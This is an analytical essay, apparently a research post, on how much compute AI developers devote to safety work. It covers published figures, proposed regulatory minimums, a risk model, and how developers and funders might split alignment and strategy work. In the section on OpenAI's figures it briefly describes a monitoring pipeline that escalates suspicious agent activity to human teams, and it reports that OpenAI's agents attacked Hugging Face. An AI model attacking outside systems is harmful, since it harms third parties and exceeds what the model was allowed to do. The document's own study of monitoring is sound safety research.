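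A long window also leaves time to improve AI systems' strategic judgment. In a comment on the AI 2040 scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project accepted that making AI systems good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Plan A relies on having many years with systems of roughly human ability, which many people could use. In a six-month window, people would probably have to keep making the big strategic choices themselves, so human strategists would need to do much of their thinking beforehand.

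A team may not know how long its window is. Forecasts are easy to get, but forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, so the team may have less time than a forecast suggests. Overestimating the window is also worse than underestimating it. A team that underestimates it will have done some research that later systems could have done better, but one that prepares for ten years and gets six months may not have time to finish either the agreement or the alignment research.

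## How large safety compute is and where more could come from

The plans so far divide a fixed number of agents between alignment research and strategy work. But a company's leaders decide how many agents its safety team has. They could provide more by serving fewer customers or doing less capability research, and that might matter more than how the team divides its agents. Companies have published only a few figures on safety compute, and no two measure the same thing.

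### What the published figures count

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which began publishing how it allocates compute in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work accounted for about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

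That 6% leaves out the compute that serves customers. Gan cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which shows the company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If research and development used between half and three-quarters of this, and the July week was typical, safety work used 3% to 4.5% of the total, or about $170 million to $250 million in three months. In the earlier example, 200 agents working around the clock for 13 weeks cost about $1.7 million in model fees, so a company of this size could put all 200 on strategy work for about 1% of its safety compute. At that scale, strategy work takes very few chips from alignment research, and the two compete mainly for reviewers and senior staff.

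The 6% is a rough estimate based on what Gan calls best-effort labels for a single week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers the estimate conservative, and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. It's also unclear what the label covers. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the category as "safety monitoring". If much of the 6% goes to checking the actions of Anthropic's own agents, less goes to research.

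Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, which reporters interpret differently. Mint and Business Today take it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, in which case it doesn't measure safety work. Even 6% is 60 times the 0.1% in Cotra's imagined company, although her figure is a share of workers and Anthropic's is a share of compute.

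OpenAI's recent figure of 20% is for monitoring overhead. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI expanded after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Detectors read a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

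OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (compute used to run trained models) that it monitors. The system covers OpenAI's more capable models when they use tools in certain kinds of training and testing, and Astra whenever it uses tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI won't bill customers for the added compute.

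A company with 100 units of compute might monitor workloads that use 30 of them, and the monitoring might take 6 more units. Another company with the same amount of compute might use 6 units for alignment experiments. Both could report that they devote about 6% of their compute to safety, but only the experiments would help align the next generation of models.

In 2023, OpenAI promised compute for alignment research itself, which Gan describes as 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. A fixed amount like this becomes a smaller share of the total as a company grows. If a company with 100 units doubles its compute every year, it has 1,600 units after four years, and the 20 units it promised are 1.25% of that. A pledge of 20% of each year's compute would amount to far more.

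### Dividing the pool or doubling it

Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and gives 6 to safety, with 4.5 for alignment research and 1.5 for strategy work. Moving 10% of the safety pool from one to the other shifts only 0.6 units. Doubling the pool adds 6 units and cuts the 94 units left for other research by 6.4%.

In the product model, the earlier elasticities of 0.3 for alignment and 0.1 for strategy make the best alignment share 75%. The table shows how much each change multiplies the chance of success in this model.

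| Change | Chance of success multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Alignment share from 65% to 75% | 1.01 |
| Alignment share from 25% to 35% | 1.09 |
| Alignment share from 25% to 75% | 1.25 |
| Pool doubled, same split | 1.32 |

Doubling the pool therefore does more good than correcting a split that is off by 50 points. These results hold only while both chances are well below 100%, and they assume that everything the team needs doubles, not only its chips. The time people have to check the work is harder to double. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for automated review each week, and about 50 of those reach a person.

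Gan assumes a smaller benefit. In Gan's model, half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. Doubling the compute then speeds up learning by

0.5 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 21%

This is still much more than a team would gain by moving from a 65/35 split to the best one. But a team can change its split right away, while doubling the pool requires a law or a decision by the company's leaders, and strategy work may have only a small chance of bringing that about.

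### A minimum share for published safety research

The most specific proposal for increasing safety compute is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. One of its options is for the American government to require each leading company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The percentages are examples, and the proposal is tentative.

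The customer minimum lets companies keep earning money while they do less capability research. A company could get around the minimum by having an outside firm use its models to produce training data and then buying the data back, so the AI Futures Project would also bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check that the customers were real.

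The safety minimum is harder to enforce because someone has to decide what counts as safety research, a problem Cotra had already raised. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would struggle to decide this, since companies know more about their own research and most of it probably mixes safety with capabilities. It suggests instead requiring companies to publish the code and results of everything they do with this compute, with limited exceptions.

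Publication works as a substitute for a definition because it changes what companies gain. Suppose a company spends $10 million on an experiment that makes training cheaper. Keeping the method secret gives it an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish, they get the same saving without paying for the experiment. A company that had to publish would therefore have little reason to use its safety compute for capability research, even if no auditor could tell that research from safety work.

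The rule could also make safety research less relevant to the systems that matter most. Companies won't want to reveal how their best models work, so they may run the published experiments on older models or different code. Publication also doesn't guarantee good research, since a company could meet its quota with repetitive experiments that reveal nothing valuable to competitors.

The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute for safety, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum to about 25% once the rules seemed to be working. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold details of their work, but the auditors would make sure that companies published any capability advances. In another approach, which the AI Futures Project considers competitive with this one, auditors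 would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from using any capability insights in its best models.

### Whether forecasting and policy work would count

The AI Futures Project describes safety compute as a way to study and manage the risks of the systems companies build. A forecast of how a company's next model might fail fits this description well. A draft treaty fits less well, and an estimate of a rival's progress may not fit at all.

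Many forecasts and policy papers would easily satisfy a publication rule, because publishing them doesn't help competitors train better models. But some strategy work loses its value when everyone can read it. For example, a company can't publish the least it would accept in a negotiation, or a response plan that names its security weaknesses. The rule would therefore favour public forecasts and designs for treaty inspections over confidential advice to a company's leaders.

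Whether strategy work counts would make little difference to how much compute a company had to set aside. A quarter of Anthropic's spending in the second quarter of 2026 would be about $1.4 billion, while the earlier program of 1,000 updated forecasts a week would cost $18,000 over the same period. Strategy work would use far more compute if it included training agents to negotiate, but that training also produces a commercially useful product, so it is the kind of mixed research the publication rule is for.

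Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. This could be more useful for strategy work, since an independent forecasting group might have good analysts but little compute. But the government would still have to decide which nonprofits qualified, which is a version of the question that publication was supposed to avoid.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a proposal with a broader purpose. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If AI crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources out of that research. The resources could go to running existing models, developing new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer. This safety research includes making society more resilient as well as making models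 safer, so some of it could have nothing to do with alignment. No compute would move until there was evidence of danger, but someone would have to choose good thresholds and notice in time that AI had crossed them.

In the regime that the AI Futures Project thinks would be ideal, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would cap that risk, for example at 1% a month. Unlike a compute minimum, this would reward companies for using slower but safer methods. But the cap depends on forecasts of rare events, which people can seldom check against past cases. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors to report low risks, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

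### Taking compute from customers or capability research

Gan uses a model to examine whether the compute for extra safety research should come from customers or capability research. In the reference case, a company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding until it outperforms the best experts at virtually all intellectual work. With the reference split, this period lasts 18 months and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes both figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the results depend on those judgments and aren't independent estimates of the risk.

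The chance of catastrophe in a given month depends on

(state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

State risk accumulates each month that a company runs a model of a given capability. Step risk comes from each advance to a stronger model, however fast it happens. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves all later danger. Safety research raises S at the rate described above. The pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, and a given amount of compute achieves ten times as much by the end because better models do better research. The company's total compute doubles every six months.

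Under these equations, doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 65% if the compute comes from customers, who lose about 6% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. If it comes from capability research, the probability falls to about 63%, and the company reaches the endpoint about 18 days later.

Taking compute from capability research reduces danger more, since slower progress gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models. How much the delay hurts them depends on what happens after the endpoint. Gan assumes the company will then no longer need capability research and can use those chips to serve customers.

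If customers can use all the freed compute, their share jumps from 45% to 95% after the endpoint. They then lose a lot from each month of delay, so it's better to take the extra safety compute from customers during the 18 months. If they can't use more than 45%, they lose much less from delay, and it's better to take the compute from capability research. The two options break even when customers' share after the endpoint is 63.5%.

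This threshold depends heavily on the company's starting position. Gan finds that if capability research already takes more than 64% of compute, it should give up compute even if customers could later use everything. Taking one percentage point from a large research budget slows research less than taking one point from a small one. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. Based on those figures, extra safety compute should come from capability research.

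However, the 73% includes free users and Anthropic's internal use of its models, so the share that goes to capability research could be below 64%. Gan also cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute on research and development in 2024 but only about half in 2025. At a share of 50%, the answer again depends on how much compute customers can use later. It also depends on how quickly extra compute loses value to customers. Gan chose that rate instead of measuring it. Short-run data on what customers pay for AI suggest that the value falls much faster than Gan assumes, which would favour taking compute from capability research.

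Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, all the added safety compute would come from capability research, and customers would get more compute too. The project assumes that published safety research would speed up capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capability research would effectively get 10%. In Gan's equations, the 18 months would become about 28, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to roughly 20%. The 20% figure may be too optimistic, since the AI Futures Project's own illustrative figure for its risk ceiling is 40%.

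### Spending early and slowing late

Gan also finds that a company should spend most of its extra safety compute early. The next table compares four plans. In the last three, all the extra safety compute comes at customers' expense, and under each plan they lose 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months.

| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
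| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

Most of the fall from 75% to 51% comes from having more safety compute, and better timing adds about 7 points. Safety knowledge gained early reduces danger for the rest of the period. Using compute for safety early also takes less away from customers, because there are fewer chips then and the models running on them are weaker.

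In the two-step plan, the early period lasts about 12 of the 18 months. The company cuts safety's share after AI has made 30% of the progress towards the endpoint, and progress is slow at first. By then the company has four times as many chips, so 5% of them provides nearly as much computing power as 25.8% did at the start.

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down matters most late in AI development, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to be more useful for alignment and governance. It criticises fixed minimum shares, including those it suggests, because most of the time they gain comes at relatively low levels of capability.

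The two claims are partly compatible, because Gan's is about when to do safety research and the AI Futures Project's is about when to slow capability research. A company could spend heavily on safety in the first year and slow capability research in the last few months. But in Gan's model, cuts to capability research, when they are worthwhile, are also better made early. An early cut delays every later level of capability, which gives the company more time to learn before reaching each one, and it prolongs the company's exposure only to relatively safe models.

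The disagreement depends mainly on how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves. In Gan's main case, a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whether it uses weak or strong models. The model would favor late safety research over early research only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. That isn't a high bar, since capability research becomes ten times as productive in Gan's model. But even a tenfold improvement in safety research might not be enough, because less danger remains for late research to reduce.

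Front-loading also depends on early lessons still applying to stronger models. Irving doubts that experiments on today's models provide enough evidence about superintelligence. In one variant of the model, knowledge gained at the start loses half its protective effect by the endpoint. Keeping safety's share at 14.5% throughout then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 87% to 77%, compared with from 75% to 58% in the main case. This favours using compute early for research that is likely to carry over, such as methods for checking AI systems' work, and saving some for problems that appear only in stronger models.

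A late slowdown still requires early strategy work, since a legislature may need months to approve a limit on capability research. That work needs few agents, so it wouldn't conflict with front-loading alignment research.

### What strategy work could change

Gan's model treats safety research as a single activity, so it can't show how to divide safety compute between alignment research and strategy work. But strategy work could change the limits the model takes as given. One is how much value customers can lose, 11.5% in the main case. Another is how far a company can fall behind its original schedule before a rival might overtake it, which Gan sets at 12 months.

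In the main case, the 12-month limit makes no difference, because none of the best plans delays the company by more than 5.5 months. The limit on customers' losses matters much more. If a government accepted a loss three times as large, 34.5%, the lowest probability of catastrophe that Gan finds would fall from 51% to 34%, assuming customers could later use all the freed compute. In this model, persuading governments to accept larger losses would therefore reduce the risk more than gaining extra time from rivals. But a company with only a month's lead would need an agreement before it could delay for long.

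The 51% also depends on the starting risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best plan lowers it to 14%. The model assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the endpoint, and it includes only one company, which follows the regulator's instructions. Real companies would have reasons to label capability research as safety research.

That makes it valuable to know how much safety research speeds up capabilities. Gan compares a regulator who must choose a fixed plan in advance with one who already knows how safety research works. If customers can later use all the freed compute, uncertainty about how productive safety research is leaves the first regulator almost no worse off than the second. But not knowing whether safety research also advances capabilities can raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points. Agents could help reduce this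 uncertainty by repeating published safety experiments and testing whether the results also made models stronger. These tests would need technical skill and compute, but their results would mainly help regulators set the rules.

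## What a developer can best do and what a funder can best buy

The earlier examples mostly follow one team dividing its own agents. But AI companies and charitable funders both pay for alignment research and strategy work, and each can leave some of it to the other, so the best split for one depends on what the other is doing.

### How specialising can help both

A party has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if it gives up less other work to do it than another party would. Two parties can both gain by specialising this way, even if one is better at everything.

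Suppose a developer and a funder each have 100 agents for a month. The developer has better models, so each of its agents can produce either 10 alignment results or 5 strategy results. Each of the funder's agents can produce either 2 alignment results or 4 strategy results. The developer is better at both kinds of work, but it gives up 2 alignment results for every strategy result it produces, while the funder gives up only half of one.

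Now suppose the funder puts all its agents on strategy, while the developer puts 90 on alignment and 10 on strategy. The funder produces 400 strategy results, and the developer produces 900 alignment results and 50 strategy results. The funder then trades 200 of its strategy results for 200 of the developer's alignment results.

| | Alignment results | Strategy results |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, splitting its agents evenly | 500 | 250 |
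| Developer, specialising and exchanging | 700 | 250 |
| Funder, splitting its agents evenly | 100 | 200 |
| Funder, specialising and exchanging | 200 | 200 |

The developer would publish its alignment methods and the funder's analysts would give the developer their forecasts, rather than the two literally swapping results. If the developer kept its methods secret, the funder would have given up its alignment research for nothing. If the developer's leaders ignored outside analysis, the developer would do better to keep more analysts of its own.

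### What only a developer can do

A developer can run alignment experiments on models that nobody else has. Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. No outside team could have done the same, because that version came from partway through Anthropic's training. Anthropic also found that one of its agents' best methods made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. A team with only small open models could not have discovered this.

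Developers also have far more computing power. On the earlier estimate, Anthropic's safety compute cost $170 million to $250 million in one quarter of 2026, more than Coefficient Giving's largest grant for AI safety.

But much alignment research doesn't need a developer's resources. The agents that beat 28 human researchers' ideas trained small open models on one GPU for half an hour at a time, and theorists need even less. Resolution, Irving's nonprofit, considered joining an AI company, which would have given it access to models and a view of how the company trains them. It stayed independent partly because it thinks the companies' safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. It also wants to be free to raise the alarm if its researchers find only obstacles.

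OpenAI seems to agree that outsiders have something to add. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, partly to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set up the project in 2025 and has announced 60 grants and £27 million in total support for alignment research.

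A developer's comparative advantage covers only part of alignment research, mainly experiments that need its newest models, access to those models' internal activity, or large amounts of compute. A funder that left all alignment research to developers would probably get very little theory.

### Whether people believe a developer's strategy work

Developers can also do strategy work with better models than anyone else, but readers may suspect them of self-interest. In the example, if officials ignored half of the developer's strategy results for this reason, the developer would give up 4 alignment results, instead of 2, for each strategy result that officials used. The developer would have even more reason to leave strategy work to others.

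Events in 2026 provide a rough test. Critics said the limits the companies proposed would serve the companies' own interests. But people also doubted that either government would accept Plan A, which independent forecasters wrote. Independence seems to remove one reason for rejecting a proposal, but not the political ones.

The evidence on measurement is more encouraging for developers. Anthropic's claim that AI was doubling its pace of progress was close to METR's independent estimate, so it doesn't seem to have been badly inflated. METR's estimate is still more useful to a sceptical official, because METR has less to gain from a high or low figure. But METR needed Anthropic's internal data, so neither could have produced an independent estimate alone.

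These few cases can't show how large the discount is. Researchers could measure it by giving officials the same forecast under a company's name and under a nonprofit's, then comparing how far the officials changed their minds.

Some strategy work has to stay inside the company whatever outsiders think of it. Only the company can decide how long a pause it would accept, or write a response plan that covers its security weaknesses. The audience for this work is the company's own leaders, who may trust their staff more than an outside analyst.

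### Cotra's plan for funders

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described how a foundation could prepare to spend billions of dollars on AI labor. It would first track how useful AI systems are for its own work and its grantees' work. For example, it could ask how well they do the work of Forethought, Redwood Research, and its policy grantees. It would also push grantees to keep testing whether they can automate their work.

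The foundation could then move money towards whatever AI does well. If AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, Cotra said, the foundation might shift its technical grants towards more mathematical research. The same reasoning could support funding forecasting, but only where someone's decision depends on the forecasts.

Cotra would also count spending on AI labor separately from other grants. Her foundation already paid for AI subscriptions and usage credits for many grantees, but she wanted staff to see what fraction of their giving went to AI labor and whether it was rising as fast as AI capabilities. Suppose AI labor is 2% of a foundation's spending today and should be 50% when crunch time begins. The share has to grow by about 71% a year if crunch time is six years away, and fivefold each year if it is two years away. Fivefold growth is hard for an organisation that has only ever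 paid salaries.

The foundation's approval process might also have to change. Cotra said a junior employee usually proposed a grant, then two to four layers of managers considered it. She said nobody would want to approve a billion dollars for automated research this way, but she didn't know what process would be right. Wiblin worried that donors would hesitate for a long time for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm.

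Coefficient Giving has since made its process much faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee investigating it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Twelve days after its first conversation about an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, it approved $10 million for the project. But it says staff time is still the main limit on its impact.

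Cotra hoped that AI could eventually ease that limit. If AI had already automated much of the foundation, its AI team might have the equivalent of 1,000 people instead of 45, and staff would know from experience how useful AI was. Her bigger worry was that AI would become excellent at mathematics and technical safety research but remain bad at choosing grants. The foundation would then need to spend heavily on AI labor before its own staff had much reason to trust it.

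### Models that are not for sale

Cotra sees two obstacles to buying AI labor during crunch time. The leading company might refuse to sell access to its best models, or it might charge far more than a charity could pay.

A company with a large lead could keep its strongest systems for its own research and sell something only slightly better than its competitors' products. Cotra expects access to be fairly open early in crunch time, because the leading companies are closely matched and their investors want revenue. She is much less sure about later access, since gaps between companies could widen once AI speeds up its own development.

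Suppose one company is a month ahead of another. If capabilities double every six months, the leader is always about 12% ahead. If AI-driven research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same one-month lead makes the leader's systems twice as capable as its rival's. The leader would then have less need to sell its best model to stay ahead.

Access could also depend on security. Resolution expects that companies may not share their best models with outside organisations that haven't invested heavily in security, and that a company might be unable to share them if others have a say in who gets access. This would favour large organisations. If meeting the requirements cost $3 million a year, that would be 60% of a $5 million forecasting group's budget but less than 4% of an $80 million research organisation's. A funder could pay for one secure facility for several small groups to share,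 though Resolution isn't sure how far it could share its own automation tools without endangering its access to models.

The second obstacle is the price. A company can't train a stronger model on chips it has rented to a charity, so prices could rise sharply just as AI labor becomes most useful. Cotra suggests that funders hold assets that would rise in value too, such as shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. A funder could also buy its own chips, rent them out until crunch time, and then use them for safety work. It would still need an agreement with a developer to run the latest models on them.

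Suppose a funder sets aside $1 billion and the price of compute triples before it spends the money. If it holds cash, it can buy only a third of the compute it planned. If half the money is in assets that track the price of compute, it has $2 billion and can buy two-thirds. If all of it is in such assets, it can buy the full amount. If the price instead falls by half, cash buys twice as much as planned, while the assets buy only the planned amount. Holding these assets makes the amount of AI labor the funder can buy more predictable, but the funder misses out if compute gets cheaper.

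Shares are an imperfect hedge, because Nvidia's could fall while rental prices rise, for example if a rival took some of its customers. They also create a conflict of interest in strategy work. Plan A would restrict who can buy advanced chips, which could lower Nvidia's share price. If a funder with large Nvidia holdings paid for an analysis of Plan A, readers could suspect the funder of self-interest, just as they suspect the developers. The funder could publish its holdings or have someone else choose the analysts, but neither would remove the suspicion completely.

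### What funders are buying

The largest recent grant is for alignment research. Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is unconditional and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. The money will pay for researchers, AI usage, and GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

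The grant fits much of Cotra's plan, since it pays for AI labor and for theory, where proofs can make the results easier to check. But its success still depends partly on people. At $4 an hour, the price of Anthropic's alignment agents, $52 million would keep about 1,500 agents running for a year, excluding GPU costs. Suppose each agent produces one result a week, and 60 researchers can each check two a day. Over 240 working days, they could check the work of only about 550 agents. Resolution would need more researchers or quicker ways of checking to use all 1,500, so it makes sense for the extra money to depend on hiring as well as compute.

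Resolution plans to seek more money once it can show that its approach works. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution has nearly 30 staff and is looking for people to help it raise roughly ten times as much money and build partnerships with the leading AI companies. If those partnerships gave it access to unreleased models, it could do some of the research that only developers can do now.

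On 14 October 2026, Nvidia pledged to donate computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia says most of it will go to the wider British research community, with some for projects at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. The pledge averages $50 million a year, about 5% to 7% of what Anthropic's safety compute would cost annually at the rate estimated earlier.

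The donation helps cover the cost of compute, but researchers will still have to find models to run on it. The donation is for agent safety and security, so testing an agent's defences would clearly qualify, but drafting a treaty probably would not.

Much less money has gone to AI tools for strategy work. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. But according to its *Request for Proposals*, it decided in February 2026 to wind down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of these projects than announced. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through its other funds.

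The tools it asked for would have addressed several of the weaknesses of AI forecasters. One would break a vague question, such as a policy's overall effect, into smaller questions that people could forecast and later check. Another would build explicit models of cause and effect. A third would explain forecasts to decision-makers, since a good record often isn't enough to persuade them. Coefficient Giving had also considered whether the programme might speed up AI development, and judged that the benefits were more likely to outweigh the harm, partly because the sums were small.

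Smaller programmes have supported similar tools. In 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on AI tools for coordination and better reasoning.

The biggest recent grant on the strategy side seems to be the $68 million over three years that Coefficient Giving recommended for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and is adding research on the economics of AI. The grant could greatly improve forecasts and policy analysis, but it isn't entirely for strategy work, because Epoch AI also tests models' capabilities.

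| What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Resolution, alignment theory and experiments | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |
| Redwood Research, AI control and other technical research | Over $70 million over two years |
| Epoch AI, data and analysis on AI progress | $68 million over three years |
| Coefficient Giving's call for AI forecasting and reasoning tools | $8–10 million planned, later reduced |

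### Comparing the totals

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August. Other funders have contributed too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments that one research nonprofit received in 2025.

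There is no comparable total for strategy work. Coefficient Giving funds AI policy work separately, and its total for technical safety includes field-building, which may train people for either kind of work. Two of its calls for proposals allow a narrower comparison. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reports that Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million on its call for technical safety research. That is four or five times what it planned for its call for forecasting and reasoning tools.

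In the earlier model with starting stocks, a gap like this would be a reason to give strategy work the next unit of labor, unless its elasticity was much lower. But part of the gap reflects how little forecasts cost. At $1.40 each, even $1 million would pay for more than 700,000 of them.

The case for more funding is stronger for tools the market neglects, such as those for checking compliance with an AI treaty. A funder could also pay for the people who would use them. A well-funded team of former officials might get more from a cheap forecasting system than a team of engineers would from an expensive one.

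More money may be coming. Resolution expects it from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who became rich when Anthropic listed on the stock market. EA Funds is starting a Transformative AI Fund, mainly for technical safety and governance, because it expects a lot of new money and thinks too few organisations are ready to use it. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

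Spending early differs from Cotra's idea of having billions of dollars ready for crunch time, but a funder can do some of both. Hiring researchers and introducing officials to an idea take time, so money for them is most useful early. Money for AI labor can wait, since later models will do more for the same price unless compute becomes much more expensive. If the new donors arrive, Coefficient Giving can afford to spend more of its own money now.

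Donors who own large amounts of AI company stock may have a financial interest in the policies their grantees study. Such an interest matters less for a mathematical proof than for a policy proposal. Funders without such investments may therefore have a comparative advantage in funding strategy work.

### When the division of roles breaks down

A funder would be unwise to assume that developers will do their share of alignment work. Cotra's main worry was that companies wouldn't carry out their safety plans. In the example, the developer put 90 of its 100 agents on alignment. If it moved all 100 to commercial products, the funder would have to buy both alignment and strategy work itself, or spend more on strategy work that might change the developer's mind.

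Having access only to worse models doesn't necessarily change what a funder should buy. Suppose developers keep their best models private, which halves the output of the funder's agents to 1 alignment result or 2 strategy results each. The funder still gives up only half an alignment result for each strategy result, so the funder should still specialise in strategy.

The roles reverse if the restriction hurts strategy work much more. Suppose each of the funder's agents can still produce 2 alignment results but only half a strategy result. The funder then gives up 4 alignment results for each strategy result, while the developer gives up only 2. The funder should therefore buy alignment research, and the developer should do the strategy work.

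If companies restricted every kind of use, outside groups could easily be left without a model good enough for strategy work. A funder might then buy alignment experiments on open models and pay human analysts for policy and negotiation. On alignment problems with a reliable score, a weaker model can make up for poor judgment by trying hundreds of methods. It can't do that with a draft treaty, because somebody has to choose among the drafts, and bad advice may be worse than none.

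In late 2026, restrictions on AI models seem to hinder alignment research more than strategy work. Start-ups can build excellent forecasting systems, but Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 kept it out of the independent trial of open-ended research. Rules meant to stop outsiders from building stronger AI systems may have this effect because alignment research uses many of the skills needed to build them.

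If developers alone had models good enough for strategy work, most of the analysis would come from the companies that officials have most reason to doubt. A developer could let a few outside analysts use its best models on its own secure systems, as Anthropic let METR use its internal data. The analysts would have to be free to publish conclusions the developer disliked and to ask about its own plans.

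A secret lead would be harder to deal with, because funders might not know that their models had become much weaker than the best ones. They could keep paying for strategy work that a developer's internal systems did far better, or trust a forecast of AI progress that ignored the most advanced system in the world. If developers published their best internal benchmark scores every three months, as Cotra proposes, funders would know how far behind their models were and when to change what they buy.
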